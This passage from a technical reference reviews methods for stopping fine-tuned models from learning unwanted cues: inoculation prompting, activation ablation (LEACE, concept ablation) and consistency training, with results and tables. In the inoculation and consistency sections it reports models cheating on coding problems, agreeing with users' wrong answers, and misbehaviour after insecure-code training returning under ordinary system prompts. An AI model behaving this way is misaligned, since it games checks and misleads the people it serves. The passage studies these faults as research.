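In another instruction-following condition, SFT scored 0.000 at both 10% and 90%, so these scores cannot show whether a stronger correlation does more harm. DPO had a higher mean at 10%, 0.119, but almost all of that came from the 3B model, which scored 0.340. The 8B and 70B models scored 0.013 and 0.003.

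The methods also use different training data. DPO and KTO use bad answers as well as good ones, and a bad answer that follows the shortcut can act as a counterexample. Any advantage for DPO or KTO may therefore come partly from the extra data rather than the method.

### Naming the unwanted cue during training

Inoculation prompting changes only the training prompts. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, fine-tunes the model on the original answers, and leaves the instruction out when the model is used. The study of 37 cues took the reverse approach, with prompts that named the cue the model was supposed to use.

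Tan and colleagues tried the method on their mathematics problems with answers in capitalised Spanish. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 answered other prompts in English, though still often in capitals. When they trained a model on their mixture of Spanish and French answers and added the instruction only to the Spanish half, it answered in French.

Their explanation is that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. Suppose a model gives the first Spanish word of an answer a probability of 0.001 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The loss on that word is 6.9 without the instruction and 0.1 with it. When the instruction is present, learning to speak Spanish in general would therefore reduce the loss very little.

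Another experiment supports this explanation. Tan and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant named Alice answers in capitals and one named Bob answers in Spanish. Prompts that relied on one of these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned it.

#### The restaurant-review task

In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a spurious correlation. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. Whether a review mentioned ambiance narrowed the possible ratings but didn't determine the exact one, much as a template in the 800-name example identifies the domain but not the answer. The prompts also listed the topics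 of each review, which made the correlation easier to learn.

The test data reversed the correlation, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. During training, a typical inoculation prompt stated that reviews in the ambiance category "have higher sentiment than other reviews". The researchers tried six such prompts and trained at least ten models for each result.

Models trained with the instruction did much better on the reversed data than those trained without it. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. Instructions about an irrelevant category, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well, so the benefit did not come just from using different prompts in training and testing. Describing the correlation worked better than telling the model to give certain reviews a higher rating.

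A simpler alternative is to train as usual and add a warning to the test prompt. Wichers and colleagues told the model that ratings could range from 0 to 4 "regardless of category", but this made only a small difference.

They also repeated the experiment with food as the misleading topic and without the list of topics in the prompt. Inoculation again did better than the alternatives, although the correlation was less obvious to the model. When the training data had no spurious correlation, the instruction did not significantly reduce accuracy.

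#### Choosing an instruction

The more strongly a prompt produced the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it tended to work. This correlation was 0.90 in the restaurant task and ranged from 0.57 to 0.69 in three other tasks, on cheating in code, agreeing with wrong answers and writing abusive replies. A developer can therefore compare prompts on the original model before training it.

Wichers and colleagues explain this with an approximate formula:

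change in behaviour without the instruction = *k* × (level in the training data − original model's level with the instruction)

Here *k* measures how well the effect of training carries over to prompts without the instruction. The table gives the predictions for an invented example in which 95% of the training answers show an unwanted behaviour, the original model shows it 10% of the time, and *k* is 1.

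| Instruction used in training | Original model's level with it | Predicted change | Level after training, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | +85 points | 95% |
| weak | 50% | +45 points | 55% |
| strong | 90% | +5 points | 15% |

In a test with GPT-4.1 mini and various writing styles, *k* was usually close to 1. The formula also predicts that an instruction can stop the model from learning a behaviour the developer wants, if the instruction produces that behaviour too. In one test of this, the researchers wanted the model to become more empathetic but not more playful. Asking for playful answers during training prevented it from learning either trait, because playful answers also tend to be empathetic.

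The formula does not cover every case. None of the instructions made the base version of Qwen 2 cheat on coding problems before training, probably because the model had not learned to follow instructions. The formula therefore predicts no benefit from inoculation, but inoculation still reduced cheating.

#### Limits of inoculation

Small changes in wording can matter a lot. In the task on agreeing with wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Early results also suggested that inoculation may become less effective with longer training in some tasks.

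The developer has to know about the unwanted behaviour, though not always in detail. When Tan and colleagues tied insecure code to a marker in the prompt, an inoculation that mentioned only "an unusual token" greatly reduced the marker's effect. A vague description may not be enough for a spurious correlation, however, because more specific descriptions of the ambiance cue worked better.

Inoculation can also leave the unwanted behaviour in place under certain prompts. When a test prompt told the restaurant models to rely on ambiance, the inoculated ones did so more than the others. This matters little if nobody gives such an instruction, but Dubiński and colleagues found a more serious case. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". On the standard test, this prevented much of the broader misbehaviour that training on insecure code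 otherwise causes, but the misbehaviour returned under other system prompts, including harmless ones.

In that experiment, every training example included the instruction. The model could therefore associate bad behaviour with any system prompt, not just with the words "malicious" and "evil". A developer who uses inoculation should test the model with several ordinary system prompts as well as with none.

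A researcher could apply the method to the 800 invented names by stating in each training prompt which template goes with which domain. The restaurant results make this worth trying, but they don't show that a model would connect such a description with its own use of sentence patterns.

### Removing the cue from the activations

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025, which during training removes the directions in a model's activations that represent an unwanted concept. The model can't use those directions to reduce its loss, so it has to learn the task another way. An earlier related paper, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), removed features from a trained classifier after a person had judged them irrelevant to its task.

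Both approaches leave the training data unchanged but require access to the model's activations, which customers who fine-tune a closed system don't have. Wichers and colleagues consider inoculation simpler because it changes only prompts.

Ravuru and Srivastava found that a related method, LEACE, can reduce a model's accuracy. LEACE calculates which directions in the activations carry a given property and removes them. When they used it on the patterns they had found in MultiNLI, BERT lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary examples. On SNLI, BERT's accuracy fell from 80.1% to 62.6%, while RoBERTa's fell only from 84.3% to 82.3%. LEACE helped BERT on CivilComments, raising the lowest group accuracy from 59.0% to 65.4%, but retraining the last layer worked better.

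#### When two cues share a direction (this reference's own analysis)

Some of this damage may occur because the unwanted cue and the intended one lie in similar directions. Let **a** be the vector for the intended cue and **b** the vector for the unwanted one, with an angle θ between them. Removing everything in the direction of **b** leaves this share of the squared length of **a**:

1 − cos² θ

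Projecting out the direction that represents a spurious cue also removes part of the intended cue's representation if the two directions overlap. The intended cue's direction keeps 96% of its squared length if the cosine between them is 0.2, but only 36% if it is 0.8. Negation in inference data is a plausible case of overlap, because it is a misleading sign of contradiction but a model also has to understand it to do the task.

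Sentence patterns may be easier to remove. Acevedo and colleagues removed the syntax centroid from DeepSeek-V3's activations without making paraphrases harder to match, which suggests that pattern and meaning overlap little, at least in the best layers. A researcher could remove the same kind of centroid while fine-tuning OLMo-2 and then repeat the cross-domain test. Comparing the result with that of removing randomly chosen directions would show whether any improvement came from removing the pattern.

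### Training a model to be consistent

A model that ignores irrelevant cues should give the same answer when only those cues change. Consistency training rewards a model for doing this, usually without any correct answers from people, so it can reward answers that are consistent but wrong.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani tested seven versions of consistency training on several faults, including the restaurant shortcut. They first fine-tuned open-weight models on reviews in which ambiance went with positive sentiment. Five versions then had each model label other prompts and trained it on those labels. The other two trained it to respond the same way to prompts with and without a misleading cue.

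The table shows how often each method reduced reliance on ambiance in models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. A negative change is an improvement.

| Method | Procedure | Runs that improved | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | keep the most probable of three answers | 28% | +2.2 |
| Diverse decoding | generate answers in three ways and let a ranking model choose | 61% | −3.9 |
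| Multi-view consistency | keep answers that agree across formats | 36% | +2.5 |
| Self-refinement | have the model revise its draft | 48% | +0.1 |
| Self-rewarding | have the model score its own answer | 60% | −2.7 |
| Activation consistency | match activations with and without the cue | 30% | +9.5 |
| Bias-augmented consistency | match answers with and without the cue | 70% | −13.2 |

Half of the 173 runs, a few of which used 70-billion-parameter models, reduced reliance on the shortcut, which is what chance would produce. Africa and Mani report no significant effect for any single method. Consistency training therefore did not reliably reduce reliance on the restaurant shortcut or systematically increase it.

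The 13.2-point improvement is also hard to interpret. In an appendix, models trained with bias-augmented consistency average 0.257 on MMLU, a four-option general knowledge test where guessing gives 0.25. Models trained on their own labels average about 0.52. A model that has lost much of its general ability may follow a shortcut less often without getting better at judging reviews. The size of this loss is uncertain because the appendix's averages by method and by base model don't agree.

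Training a model on its own labels might have little effect. If the model follows the shortcut in 90% of its answers, and its most confident answers follow it just as often, then about 90% of the new labels will too. Choosing among more answers doesn't help unless the selection favours those that don't follow the shortcut. In Africa and Mani's data on other faults, the scores used for selection were mostly poor at identifying faulty answers.

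Consistency training made another learned habit worse. Africa and Mani trained models on mathematics problems in which the user suggested an answer and was always right, so a model could either check the answer or agree with the user. Afterwards, the models often agreed with users who were wrong. Only 25% of 174 runs of consistency training reduced this habit. The five methods that use the model's own labels made it 19.8 percentage points more common on average in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but hardly changed it in the instruct version.
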